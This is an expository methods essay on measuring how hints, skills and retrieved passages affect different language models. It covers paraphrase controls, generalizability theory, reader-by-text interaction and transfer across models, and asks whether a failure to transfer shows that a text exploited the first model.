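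The worked example concerns negative campaign advertisements, which lower turnout by an average of 8 percentage points. A simple comparison of people who saw negative advertisements with people who saw other ones gives a fall of 10.7 points, because the two kinds also differ in how often they focus on policy, which itself affects turnout. Adding participants would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. The comparison would be correct if the policy focus were equally common in both kinds of advertisement, or if it had no effect on turnout.

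A second problem with using a single text for each condition is that the measured effect may hold only for that wording, because the feature of interest can interact with unmeasured features of the text. Fong and Grimmer examined 29 survey experiments in two leading political science journals and found that 97% used only one text per condition. In 66%, another feature could have been confounded with the one of interest. A test that compares one hint with one paraphrase also uses only one text per condition.

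The reader may also not notice the feature that the experimenter labelled. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) assumes that the label matches the feature the reader perceives, and justifies this assumption for features defined by particular words. "Useful content" is harder to define, because a passage that an expert labels as useful can contain nothing that helps a given model.

### Several versions and blind checks

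The main remedy is to use many versions of each text. Fong and Grimmer tested whether reminding Americans of a US commitment to Hong Kong increased support for helping protesters there. They wrote the reminder in 100 ways and varied the arguments that appeared with it. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reminder raised support by 5.2 points in the first experiment and 2.7 in a second. The reminders often included dates, which could have had their own effect. Because only some versions had dates, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for them, and the estimates fell slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5. With one version per condition, they would have had to run the experiment again.

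For a hint or instruction file, several independent paraphrases can serve the same purpose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a file raises the score on fresh tasks by 20 points, and five paraphrases raise it by 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16. The original's gain is well outside the paraphrases' range and 6 points above their average, so about 6 points seem to depend on the original wording, unless the paraphrases lost some of its meaning. If the original had gained 15, nothing would suggest that its wording was special. The paraphrases should come from different people or models, because versions from one source can have similar wording.

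Blind checks help find meaning that a paraphrase has lost or added. People who don't know the scores compare each paraphrase with the original and list every fact or instruction that appears in only one of them. They can miss content that a model would use, as with the garbled strings that models could read but people could not. An experimenter can therefore also have several models answer questions about each version. Neither check would detect a signal like the one in the number sequences, which have no evident meaning to compare.

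Experimenters also have to avoid choosing the explanation after seeing the scores. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data, using one part to decide which features matter and the other, only once, to estimate their effects. In a survey about immigration, the labels they had chosen on the first part turned out to be inaccurate on the second. Changing the labels after seeing the second part would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they surveyed another 1,000 people. Similarly, an experimenter who notices that versions with bullet points scored well needs new tasks to test whether the bullet points raised the scores.

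An experimenter can match the versions of a text too closely. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that are consequences of the treatment, such as the harsh tone of a negative advertisement. Similarly, a worked solution is longer than a bare rule because it contains more steps. If the experimenter cuts the solution to the rule's length, the comparison no longer measures the value of those steps.

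## Measuring text-by-reader interaction with a panel of readers

A test on one text and one reader cannot show how typical that pair is. To find out, an experimenter can give several texts to a panel of several readers, measure the gain for every combination, and enter the results in a table with a row for each reader and a column for each text. Each gain is then the sum of five parts:

gain = overall mean + text effect + reader effect + text-by-reader interaction + noise

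The overall mean is the average gain across the whole table. A text's effect is its average gain minus the overall mean, and a reader's effect is calculated the same way. Adding the overall mean and the two effects gives a predicted gain for each cell. The interaction is the part of the gap between actual and predicted gain that would persist if the experimenter repeated the measurement, and the rest is noise.

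Here is an invented example:

| | Text A | Text B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader 1** | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| **Reader 2** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Text A's effect is +2 and Reader 1's is +1, so the predicted gain for that pair is 7 + 2 + 1 = 10. The actual gain is 12, which leaves 2 points for interaction and noise.

A text's average gain in the panel, which is the overall mean plus the text effect, estimates the shared component. The reader effect and the interaction both belong to the reader-specific component. The reader effect raises or lowers a reader's gains from all texts equally, so without interaction every reader would rank the texts in the same order. The same text could still help some readers and hurt others, since a text that adds 3 points on average would lower the score of a reader whose effect is −5. We can't tell from any of the five parts whether a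 text informs its readers or exploits them.

### Separating interaction from noise

An experimenter who measures each cell only once can't tell interaction from noise. Repeated runs separate them, because only the noise changes from run to run. Suppose single runs of the same cell have a variance of 60 squared points. Averaging three runs per cell cuts this to 20. If the gaps between actual and predicted gains have a variance of 30, after the usual correction for estimating the averages from the same table, noise accounts for 20 of that and interaction for the other 10. With one run per cell, the gaps would have had a variance of about 70, and the experimenter could not have told how much of that was interaction.

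Repeating one part of an experiment reveals only the noise from that part. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from a benchmark being a finite sample of possible questions. Rerunning the same questions measures and reduces only prediction noise. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), the correlation between repeated attempts at the same coding task ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, so extra runs mostly remeasured the same differences between tasks. Even if a reader always gives the same answer, and so has no prediction noise, an interaction found on 100 questions might not appear on the next 100. If a random process wrote the texts, the experimenter also has to repeat the writing to measure the noise from that process.

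### Readers as a sample from a population

*Generalizability theory*, introduced by Lee Cronbach and colleagues in 1963, is a framework from educational and psychological testing that treats the conditions of a measurement as a sample from a larger set. For example, a student's essay mark depends on the topic and the examiner as well as on how well the student writes. Cronbach's group, quoted in Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981), describe the ideal score as the person's average over every topic and examiner the decision-maker would accept. The theory calls this the *universe score*.

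When we apply the theory to texts, the text takes the student's place and the reader takes the examiner's. A text's universe score is its average gain over all the readers in a stated population. The investigator chooses the population. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives the example of one investigator who accepts college teachers with a doctorate in English as raters and another who is interested in high school teachers. The two investigators are answering different questions, and each has to state which raters count.

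An analysis has two steps. A *G study* estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a *D study* uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be. For a panel in which every reader receives every text, the reliability of the resulting ranking of texts is:

reliability = V(text) ÷ [V(text) + V(interaction and noise) ÷ *n*]

V is variance and *n* is the number of readers. Reader effects do not appear because the same readers read every text, so the effects cancel when texts are compared. They do matter for estimating a text's average gain in the population, since a panel of unusually responsive readers would make every text look better.

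Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the theory with simulated data, which don't describe the behaviour of any real model. In the simulation, three models use four wordings of the same instructions to rate 120 requests by learners of English. Repeated runs of any one model and wording agree closely, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 if the researcher wants the result to hold for other models and wordings. Five runs of one model and wording raise it to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings each raise it to 0.88.

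The researcher must also decide whether to treat the readers as *random* (a sample that stands for other readers) or *fixed* (the only readers that matter). A company that will only ever use three particular models can treat them as fixed, and their interactions with a text then become part of what it wants to measure. In Kishore's example, treating the three models as fixed raises the reliability of the largest single-run design from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure supports a claim about those three models only.

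Shavelson and Webb call the estimated variances the Achilles heel of the theory because they are unstable in samples of the usual size. Some estimates are even negative, which is impossible for a true variance, and Cronbach's group suggested replacing these with zero.

### Spreadsheet skills in five readers

Tang and colleagues report enough results for a small analysis of this kind. They took the skills that their system developed with three source models and gave them to five readers. The table shows the gains in percentage points on the 280 spreadsheet tasks:

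| Reader | Score without a skill | Gain with Qwen-3.5-4B's skills | Gain with Qwen-3.6-27B's skills | Gain with Gemini-3.5-Flash's skills | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | +6.5 | +18.4 | +8.4 | +11.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | +0.7 | +26.2 | +24.5 | +17.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | −0.2 | +40.9 | +35.2 | +25.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | −11.2 | +23.7 | +20.5 | +11.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | −32.4 | +12.9 | +26.1 | +2.2 |
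| **Average** | 35.7 | −7.3 | +24.4 | +22.9 | +13.3 |

Because the scores average three runs of the procedure, a column represents a source model and not a single file.

The three text effects are −20.7, +11.1 and +9.6. The sum of their squares, multiplied by five, the number of readers, is 3,209. The same calculation for the reader effects, with three texts per reader, gives 876. The squared gaps between the 15 gains and their predictions add up to 898. The total is 4,983, so the text accounts for 64% of the variation, the reader for 18%, and interaction plus noise for 18%.

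Using scores instead of gains would have made the reader's share 43%, because some models score much higher than others when given no skill. The amount of interaction would have been the same, because subtracting a reader's baseline shifts every value in that reader's row equally. For the same reason, an error in the baseline distorts the reader effect but not the interaction.

*Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026) tested every pairing of three models as creators and users of skills. Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest average score as a user. The paper treats this as a sign that stronger models make better use of skills, but the score also includes what the model could do without them. The paper also found that all three users had their best average with skills created by Qwen3.7-Plus. This result avoids the problem because it compares the same user's scores with skills from different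 creators.

In Tang and colleagues' table, four of the 15 cells account for 90% of the total squared gap between the measured gains and those predicted from the averages. These cells pair Qwen-3.5-4B and Gemini-3.5-Flash with their own skills and with each other's. Qwen-3.5-4B gained 6.5 points from its own skills, against a predicted loss of 9.6. Gemini-3.5-Flash gained 26.1 points from its own, against a predicted gain of 11.8. With the other's skills, each did 12 to 14 points worse than predicted. This fits Xiong and Tan's finding that a trained skill writer works best with the reader it was trained with.

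Noise probably explains only a small part of these gaps. Their typical size, corrected for the averages, is 10.6 points, while a score near 50% on 280 independent tasks has a standard error of 3 points. However, skills from separate runs of the procedure could differ by more than that, and the published averages do not show how much, so the 18% cannot be divided exactly into interaction and noise.

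The shares also depend on which texts are in the table. Without the small model's skills, the text's share falls from 64% to under 1%, and the reader's rises to 81%. Almost all of the original text effect came from the difference between one poor source and two good ones.

The reliability estimates also show that this panel can identify the poor source but cannot rank the other two. For the full table, the estimated variances are 298 squared points for text, 36 for reader and 112 for interaction plus noise, which give a reliability of 0.73 for ranking sources with one reader and 0.93 with five. Without the small model's skills, the estimated text variance is negative, and setting it to zero makes the reliability zero.

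### The worst cell and a skill that failed its own source

With the small model's skills, Gemini-3.5-Flash fell from 50.5% to 18.1%, a loss of 32.4 points. The averages alone predict 18.5 points of that loss, and the other 13.9 are interaction plus noise. Both averages include this cell, which pulls them down.

In their error analysis, Tang and colleagues found two causes of the stronger model's loss. The skills included the small model's workarounds, such as single-line Python commands, which hindered the stronger model. They also broke diagnosis into many small procedures, which led to redundant tool calls that could use up the model's limited number of steps before it finished the task. A rerun with a higher step limit would show how much of the loss came from running out of steps.

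On a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, the small model's skills raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's score from 33.0% to 67.5%, so the small model is not a poor source in general. Its mathematical advice seems to have transferred, unlike its advice on running code.

On OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about long Treasury documents, the small model's skills were more useful to a larger model than to the small model itself. Qwen-3.5-4B fell from 30.2% to 28.5% with its own skills, while Qwen-3.6-27B rose from 42.1% to 52.9% with the same skills. Tang and colleagues observed that small models became distracted by the long documents and went back to their default way of reading, whereas stronger models carried out the search steps that the skill described. A model can evidently write a good procedure that it cannot follow. The small model's loss is only about three of the 172 tasks, so it could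 be chance, but the larger model's gain of 10.8 points is much bigger.

The transferable share is also misleading in this case. The other four readers gained 3.5 points on average, but dividing by the source's −1.7 gives about −200%, which wrongly suggests that the text harmed them. The two larger source models clearly gained from their own spreadsheet skills, and the share for those skills was 50% for Qwen-3.6-27B and 85% for Gemini-3.5-Flash.

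The same split of the OfficeQA gains attributes 10% of the variance to text, 68% to reader, and 22% to interaction plus noise. With the same five readers and three source models, the choice of source mattered most for spreadsheets and the choice of reader mattered most for long documents, so a variance share measured on one kind of task can't be used to predict the share on another.

### Nine readers and 800 documents

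Zhou (2026), in *Preference Is Not Intervention*, measured reader differences on a much larger scale. Nine models answered 100 factual questions, each paired with eight retrieved documents. Every model answered each question ten times: once with no documents, once with all eight, and once with each document left out in turn. Each answer received an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A document's gain is the score with all eight documents minus the score without that document. This gave 7,200 gains (9 models × 100 questions × 8 documents).

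All nine readers benefited from the documents as a set, by 0.17 to 0.39 on average. Removing a document changed the score in 13% of cases for the least sensitive reader and 37% for the most sensitive. The readers also differed in which documents affected them. In Zhou's comparison of pairs of readers, a document that affected at least one reader in a pair affected only one of them 72% of the time. When it affected both, it helped one and harmed the other 33% of the time (95% confidence interval 28% to 38%).

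Zhou split the variation in the 7,200 gains by reader, by question, and by the document's rank in the search results:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Reader | 0.4% |
| Question | 6.0% |
| Rank | 2.3% |
| Reader × question | 29.8% |
| Reader × rank | 0.8% |
| Question × rank | 23.7% |
| Reader × question × rank, plus noise | 37.1% |

The reader effect is tiny, so no reader gained much more from a typical document than the others did. The interaction between reader and question is large, with a share of 29.8%. To find out how large it would be by chance, Zhou shuffled the gains for each document among the readers 10,000 times and got a median share of 8.4%.

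The reader-by-question interaction averages over a question's eight documents, so it shows that readers differ in how much their answer to a particular question depends on the documents, but not which documents they respond to. A reader's response to a particular document is mostly in the last row, where it can't be separated from noise because each cell has only one measurement. If each of the 800 documents counts as a separate text, the text effect is the sum of the three rows without a reader, or 32%, and interaction plus noise is about 68%. Interaction plus noise was 18% for the spreadsheet skills, but those scores were averaged over 280 tasks, which removes both noise and interactions with single questions.

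The 8.4% benchmark should be treated with some caution because all eight gains for a reader and a question rely on the same score with all documents present. A lucky answer in that run would raise all eight together and look like an interaction between reader and question, and shuffling each document's gains separately breaks this link. The problem is probably small here, because eight of the nine readers used settings meant to give the same answer every time. Zhou's team also accidentally ran one of them twice. Its answers matched 96% of the time, and the sizes of its gains had a correlation of 0.98 between the two runs. The other eight readers had no such check in this experiment.

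The differences were large enough to affect readers' scores. On 50 of the questions, readers scored 0.031 higher with documents chosen using their own measured gains than with documents chosen using other readers'. But Zhou chose and tested the documents on the same questions, so selection noise may explain some of this advantage.

### Stable rankings and less stable directions

A large interaction is useful for prediction only if two readers who respond differently to one question also differ in a similar way on the next. Zhou tested this by randomly dividing the questions into two halves 1,000 times. For each division, Zhou measured how much each pair of readers differed on each half and correlated the two sets of differences. A correlation near 1 means that the pairs that differed most on one half also differed most on the other.

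Readers can differ in how they rank documents or in which documents help and which harm them. Suppose three documents produce gains of 5, 3 and 1 for one reader and 3, 1 and −1 for another. The two rankings are identical, but the third document helps the first reader and harms the second. Zhou therefore measured the stability of each kind of difference separately, using only documents that affected both readers to compare directions:

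| Setting | Stability of rankings | Stability of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, one document left out at a time, 9 readers | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Open questions, one document given alone, 13 readers | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| True-or-false claims, one document given alone, 13 readers | 0.69 | 0.75 |

In a fourth dataset, of seven models' document preferences, the stability of rankings was 0.79. Differences in ranking therefore seem to be a lasting property of readers. Differences in direction were stable for true-or-false claims but much less stable for open questions.

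Some of this instability comes from limited data, since few documents affect both readers in a pair. Zhou simulated readers with perfectly stable differences in direction and the same amount of data, and got 0.36, 0.38 and 0.81 for the three settings. The actual value is far below the simulated one in the first setting and slightly below it in the second, where Zhou says randomness in the models' answers could explain the gap.

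In the second setting, the stability of direction also depended on the type of document. It was 0.33 for documents that supported the right answer, 0.10 for misleading ones and 0.09 for irrelevant ones. A reader that resists one misleading document on an open question may therefore follow the next. But for true-or-false claims, stability was 0.71 even for misleading documents.

One possible explanation is that readers have fewer ways to respond to a document when only two answers are allowed. To test this, Zhou turned the second setting's open questions into a choice between the right answer and the one the misleading document supported. Overall stability of direction rose from 0.35 to 0.48, but the 95% range for the change runs from −0.11 to 0.40. Stability rose from 0.10 to 0.59 for misleading documents and fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.26, for supporting ones.

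The result for misleading documents comes entirely from questions that listed the right answer as option A. When the misleading answer was option A, nearly all readers switched to it after reading the document, so there were no differences between pairs to correlate. Zhou calls the evidence for this explanation suggestive.

### Does similarity predict transfer?

If two readers respond alike, documents that suit one should suit the other. Zhou tested this on 50 questions with all 81 pairings of nine source readers with nine target readers. For each question, Zhou gave the target the documents that had helped the source, adding lower-ranked documents when too few had helped. The target's loss is its score with documents chosen from its own results minus its score with documents chosen from the source's results. If similarity predicts transfer, less similar pairs should have larger losses.

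The readers' measured differences did not predict the loss. The correlation was −0.27, which is in the opposite direction from the one expected and not statistically significant. A separate measure of how similarly the models behaved did not predict the loss either, with a correlation of 0.05. The losses were also inconsistent across questions, as those on one half of the questions had a correlation of −0.28 with those on the other half.

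That last figure limits what we can conclude from the failure, because no measure of similarity could predict losses that do not repeat. There was also little to predict. Nearly half of the pairs of sources chose exactly the same documents for a question, and the average loss was 0.035 in either direction, with a standard error of 0.037. A typical choice contained only about one document that had helped the source and almost three added ones. Stable similarity in rankings was not enough to guide the choice of documents here, but similarity between readers might still predict the transfer of longer texts with larger effects, such as skills.

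The order in which a given reader prefers documents is stable, so a search system can reasonably learn it. Deciding whether to show a doubtful document at all is harder, because the system must predict whether the document will help or harm, and on open questions the reader's past responses are a poor basis for that prediction.

### Choosing the panel

A panel of many readers can contain much less evidence than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

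effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Models from the same family give the most similar judgments. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, made by combining models with different prompts, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Because of this correlation, the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

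The formula also applies to a panel's average gain, if ρ is the correlation between readers' departures from the population average. That correlation need not equal the one between judges' errors, because two models can fail on the same questions and still respond differently to a hint. It has to be estimated from measured gains on many texts. Related readers also make the interaction look small, because two versions of one model tend to gain similar amounts from a text, and that agreement looks like evidence of a shared effect.

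*SkillOpt* (2026), which describes another system for writing skills, reports gains of 3.0 to 9.4 points in all four transfers to models other than the one used in development. All the models belonged to the GPT-5.4 family, so the result supports a claim about that family. Results are more mixed in more varied panels. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised a prompt for each of 11 models and gave it to the other ten, whose accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. The two papers also used different tasks and methods, so the makeup of the panels may not be the only reason their results differ.

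An average gain can hide harm to some readers. If one text gives four readers gains of 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another gives them 20, 10, −4 and −10, the averages are the same, but the second text harms half of its readers. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles with seven models and tried each prompt on seven others. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and did not change in two. The prompt with the largest gain for its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven others worse. A prompt optimised for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models in the study, helped all seven, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Many of these changes are small, and each prompt was chosen as the best of several on the same test puzzles, which inflates its measured gain on its own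 model. A report that lists every reader's gain, with its margin of error, lets users look up the reader most like their own.

The number of readers needed depends on whether the claim is about those particular readers or a wider population. Radiologists face the same question when testing a new type of scan, because doctors differ in how well they interpret images. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about a population of readers and cases. With fewer, it recommends treating the readers as fixed, which limits the conclusions to those readers. The minimum is meant to provide a sample that could represent the population, and four related models would not do that.

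The choice of readers can determine whether a text appears to help. In Tang and colleagues' spreadsheet results, the small model's skills have an average gain of −7.3 points over all five readers. Without Gemini-3.5-Flash, the average is −1.1. Over the three Qwen models, it is +2.3, so testing only those models would have shown a small shared benefit, even though the same skills lowered the other two models' scores by 11 and 32 points. Each average is correct for its own panel, but an experimenter who names the population and picks the readers before seeing any gains cannot choose among the averages afterwards.

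## Why failing to help a second reader need not mean exploiting the first

Qwen-3.5-4B's spreadsheet skills helped that model but harmed Gemini-3.5-Flash, partly because of their low-level workarounds. Someone who saw only the scores might reason as follows:

1. The text raised reader A's score.
2. The text did not raise reader B's score.
3. A text that informs one reader also helps any other competent reader.
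4. Therefore, the text exploited a flaw in A.

The third premise is false. A text helps B only if B lacks the content, the content bears on the task, and B can use it, as Zhang and colleagues point out for retrieved passages. When A and B do the same task, the content is equally relevant to both, but B may already know it or be unable to use it. The second premise can also be false, because a small test can miss a real gain.

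B may show no gain for reasons that don't involve exploiting the first reader. It may already know what the text says, or be unable to follow it. It may need the content in another format, or lack a tool that the text requires. Its score without the text may already be near the maximum. It may abandon a better method of its own to follow the text. Or it may have gained from the text, but the test was too small to show it.

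### The same text with fewer mistakes to fix

Suppose a text fixes 60% of the questions that a reader would otherwise miss. Reader A would miss 50 questions out of 100, so A gains 30 points. Reader B would miss only 10, so B gains 6. The transferable share is 6/30, or 20%, which makes the gain look mostly reader-specific, even though the text fixes the same proportion of each reader's missed questions.

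Texts also break answers that were right before. If a reader misses a fraction *m* of the questions, and the text fixes a fraction *f* of those and breaks a fraction *b* of the rest, then:

gain = *f* × *m* − *b* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose the text in the example also breaks 8% of each reader's right answers. Reader A now gains 30 − 4 = 26 points, while B gains 6 and loses 7.2, for a net loss of 1.2 points. The text helps A and slightly harms B, even though it fixes and breaks answers at the same rates for both.

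The same calculation works for real models. Zhang and colleagues gave models the top 20 search results for each of a set of Google queries, with these results:

| | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without passages | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| Missed questions that the passages fixed | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| Right answers that the passages broke | 14.6% | 13.8% |
| Gain in points | 21.9 | 33.7 |

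Qwen3-8B gained 11.8 points more than Llama. If the passages had corrected Qwen's wrong answers and spoiled its right ones at the rates they did for Llama, Qwen would still have gained 28.5 points, because it started with more wrong answers to correct. Its lower starting score therefore explains 6.6 of the 11.8 points, or 7.3 if Qwen's rates are used for both models. Both figures are more than half of the difference.

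The broken answers are an example of a text displacing something better. On 2WikiQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama lost 37% of its right answers when given the 20 passages. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. But Zhang and colleagues also found slight losses when they gave models passages human annotators had marked as good evidence. They suggest that models rely on the passages even when they already know the answer.

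A text may fix a larger fraction of one reader's mistakes than another's. A strong reader's few remaining mistakes are often on the hardest questions, where the text may help less. An experimenter can compare two readers more fairly by using only questions that both miss without the text. Because a reader may miss a question by bad luck, the experimenter should choose the questions from one run without the text and measure the gain against a separate run without it.

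B's small gain is also harder to detect. With a separate set of 100 questions for each condition, a rise from 90% to 96% has a standard error of 3.6 points. A test at the usual 5% significance level would detect it only about 39% of the time, but would almost always detect A's rise from 50% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting B's gain, the experimenter would need about 280 questions per condition. Using the same questions in both conditions usually reduces that number.

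### Passages chosen for one model and given to another

Zhang and colleagues tested whether passages that suit one model also suit others, using Llama 3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on six datasets. A search system retrieved 20 passages for each question. Each model answered without any passage and then with each passage alone. A passage counted as useful to a model if the model was wrong without it and right with it. The models then answered the questions again, using either their own useful passages or another model's.

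On the Google queries, three of the models had these scores:

| Reader | No passages | Another model's passages | Human-chosen passages | Its own passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 36.2% | 64.4–65.9% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7% | 55.0–60.6% | 67.3% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.4% | 60.9–66.8% | 71.6% | 76.8% |

Each model did best with its own passages on all six datasets, except for Qwen3-32B on a set of Bing queries, where it scored 70.0% with its own passages and 70.7% with human-chosen ones. Human-chosen passages usually came second on the three datasets where the researchers tested them.

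Most of the gain from passages selected for one model carried over to other models, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that such passages are "not shareable". On the Google queries, Llama gained 39.9 points from its own passages, and the three Qwen models gained an average of 29.9 from the same ones, a transferable share of 75%. For Qwen3-8B's passages, the share was 67%.

Even these figures probably understate how well the passages transfer, because the researchers selected and scored the passages on the same questions, using the answer key. They also set the models to always answer the same prompt the same way. If a question had only one useful passage, the final test of a model with its own passages therefore nearly repeated the trial that had selected the passage, which gave that model an advantage over the others.

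A simple calculation shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose each of 20 worthless passages has a 2% chance of accidentally tipping a model towards the right answer. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The model would then appear to have a useful passage for a third of the questions it had missed, and it would get them right again in the final test. Another model would have only a 2% chance with the same passage. But when the researchers inspected the real useful passages that annotators had not marked, most did help to answer the question. To measure how much of the own-passage advantage was due to selection, they could let the models' answers vary between runs, choose passages using one set of runs and score them on another.

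The definition of a useful passage also lowers transfer scores. If a model can already answer a question, no passage can count as useful to it, so other models get no passage from it for that question. Suppose A can answer 40 of 100 questions without a passage, and B can answer 30, including 25 that A can also answer. Suppose also that both models can answer any question when given a passage for it. With its own passages, B scores 100. With A's passages, B answers the 60 questions that A couldn't answer alone, plus 25 of the other 40, for a score of 85. B loses 15 points even though it can use every passage as well as A can.

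On the Google queries, passages helped Qwen3-14B less when the source model could answer more of the questions alone, which fits this explanation. Qwen3-14B scored 66.8% with passages from Qwen3-8B, which could answer 24.7% alone. It scored 65.2% with passages from Qwen3-32B, which could answer 34.5%, and 60.9% with passages from Llama, which could answer 36.2%. The same pattern appeared on TriviaQA. Human annotators did not leave out passages based on what a particular model could already answer, which may be one reason their choices transferred better.

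Differences between model families probably matter too. The four models could already answer similar shares of the Bing queries, between 17.5% and 20.8%, but Qwen3-8B still did worse with Llama's passages (51.8%) than with those of the two larger Qwen models (56.3% and 54.0%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that models from the same family need more similar information.

A passage may also be harder for some models to process. The human-chosen passages that helped a model tended to have lower *perplexity* for that model, meaning that their wording was more predictable to it. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model can fail to use relevant content because it has trouble processing the text.

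When the models chose passages without the answer key, the advantage of using their own choices mostly disappeared. On the Google queries, Llama scored 59.0% with the passages it chose itself and between 59.8% and 60.2% with those the Qwen models chose. Zhang and colleagues infer that models can identify passages that are useful in general but not those that are useful to them in particular. The result also shows that the advantage depended largely on knowing which passages had already led to the right answer.

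### Beginners and experts

People also differ in what they gain from the same text. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews evidence that teaching methods very effective for beginners can stop helping, or even do harm, as learners gain experience. For example, a beginner may need an explanation beside a wiring diagram, while an experienced electrician may do better with the diagram alone.

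In a well-known experiment published in 1996, McNamara and colleagues gave each of 56 school students one of four versions of a text about heart disease. The versions covered the same material but differed in how clearly they connected it. To make the text more coherent, the researchers replaced pronouns with nouns, explained unfamiliar terms, and added words and sentences to link ideas.

On problems and questions that required connecting ideas, students who knew little about the subject did better with the most coherent version, and students who knew more did better with the least coherent one. Kalyuga (2007) notes in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* that both groups did better with the coherent version on questions about what the text had stated. So whether the coherent version helped the knowledgeable students depended on what the test measured.

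McNamara and colleagues proposed that gaps in the text made knowledgeable students work out the connections for themselves, which deepened their understanding. The clearer text gave them less reason to do so. Kalyuga suggests that the added explanations use up experts' limited working memory, because experts have to reconcile them with what they already know. In similar experiments, experts reported less mental effort with the shorter versions. Neither explanation implies that the clearer text exploited a flaw in the beginners.

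Kalyuga collected results from many experiments that compared two ways of presenting material. The table gives some of these results as effect sizes, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. Positive values favour the first method.

| Comparison | Less knowledgeable learners | More knowledgeable learners |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with explanations, or diagram alone | +1.67 | −0.44 |
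| Definitions next to unfamiliar words, or in a glossary at the end | +1.08 | −0.79 |
| Gas simulation with icons and symbols, or symbols alone | +1.60 | −1.39 |
| Worked examples for a database program, or free exploration | +0.91 | −0.31 |
| Text with interactive overviews, or without them | +1.17 | +0.38 |

The comparison of definitions and glossaries shows that format alone can matter, since both versions gave the reader the same definitions. In the gas simulation, the reversal appeared only when learners had to consider two quantities at a time. With three, the icons helped both groups. A reader who gains nothing from a text on an easy task may therefore still benefit from it on a harder one.

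In the experiment with wiring diagrams, the researchers tested trainees as beginners, trained them intensively, and tested them again with the same two formats. The explanations stopped helping as the trainees learned the material. A trained person counts here as a different reader from the beginner, yet no one would say that the explanations had exploited the beginner's ignorance. The training could not serve as a repair test for exploitation, because it taught the trainees the information in the explanations.

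Most of the experiments behind these figures had fewer than 50 people in a group, and most compared different people instead of following the same people over time. Kalyuga ordered the methods in each comparison so that the effect for beginners would be positive, which can make a small chance difference look like support for one method. Because the experiments compared two versions of the material, a negative value means that experts learned less from the fuller version than from the other one, not that they would have done better with no material.

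### Observations that distinguish the explanations

Each innocent explanation predicts something that an experimenter can check:

| Possible reason B did not gain | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|
| B already knew the content | Without the text, B correctly answers direct questions about its content |
| B cannot follow the text | B fails questions about the content even with the text available, but a simpler version with the same content helps |
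| B needs another format or tool | B gains once the experimenter converts the text or supplies the tool |
| B is near the maximum score | The text fixes a similar share of the mistakes that B does make, or B gains on harder tasks of the same kind |
| The text displaces a better method | B fails tasks that it solved before, and its working shows that it switched to the text's method |
| The test was too small | The confidence interval for B's gain includes the gain that the text's effect on A would predict |

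More than one explanation can apply. Llama, for instance, could already answer some of the Google queries without passages, and it answered some of those incorrectly when given passages.

An ordinary explanation for B's lack of improvement does not rule out that the text exploited A. B might already be near the maximum score, for example, while the text contains a string that triggers a bug in A and would do nothing for B anyway. To find out whether the text exploited A, the experimenter has to retest A after making the text's advice wrong or repairing a suspected defect in A.

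### How much evidence non-transfer provides

Although the inference from B's result to exploitation is invalid, the result can still be evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often B would fail to gain if the text exploited A than if it informed A. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds of exploitation after the result = odds before × P(no gain in B | exploits A) ÷ P(no gain in B | informs A)

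Suppose that 20% of texts like this one work mainly by exploiting A, so the odds of exploitation start at 1 to 4. Suppose also that a text that exploits A fails to help B 80% of the time, because B shares the flaw in the other cases, and that a text that informs A fails to help B 40% of the time, for any of the six innocent reasons. Failure is then twice as likely if the text exploits A (0.8/0.4 = 2), so when a text fails to help B, the odds of exploitation double to 1 to 2. The probability of exploitation rises from 20% to 33%, which means the text still probably informed A.

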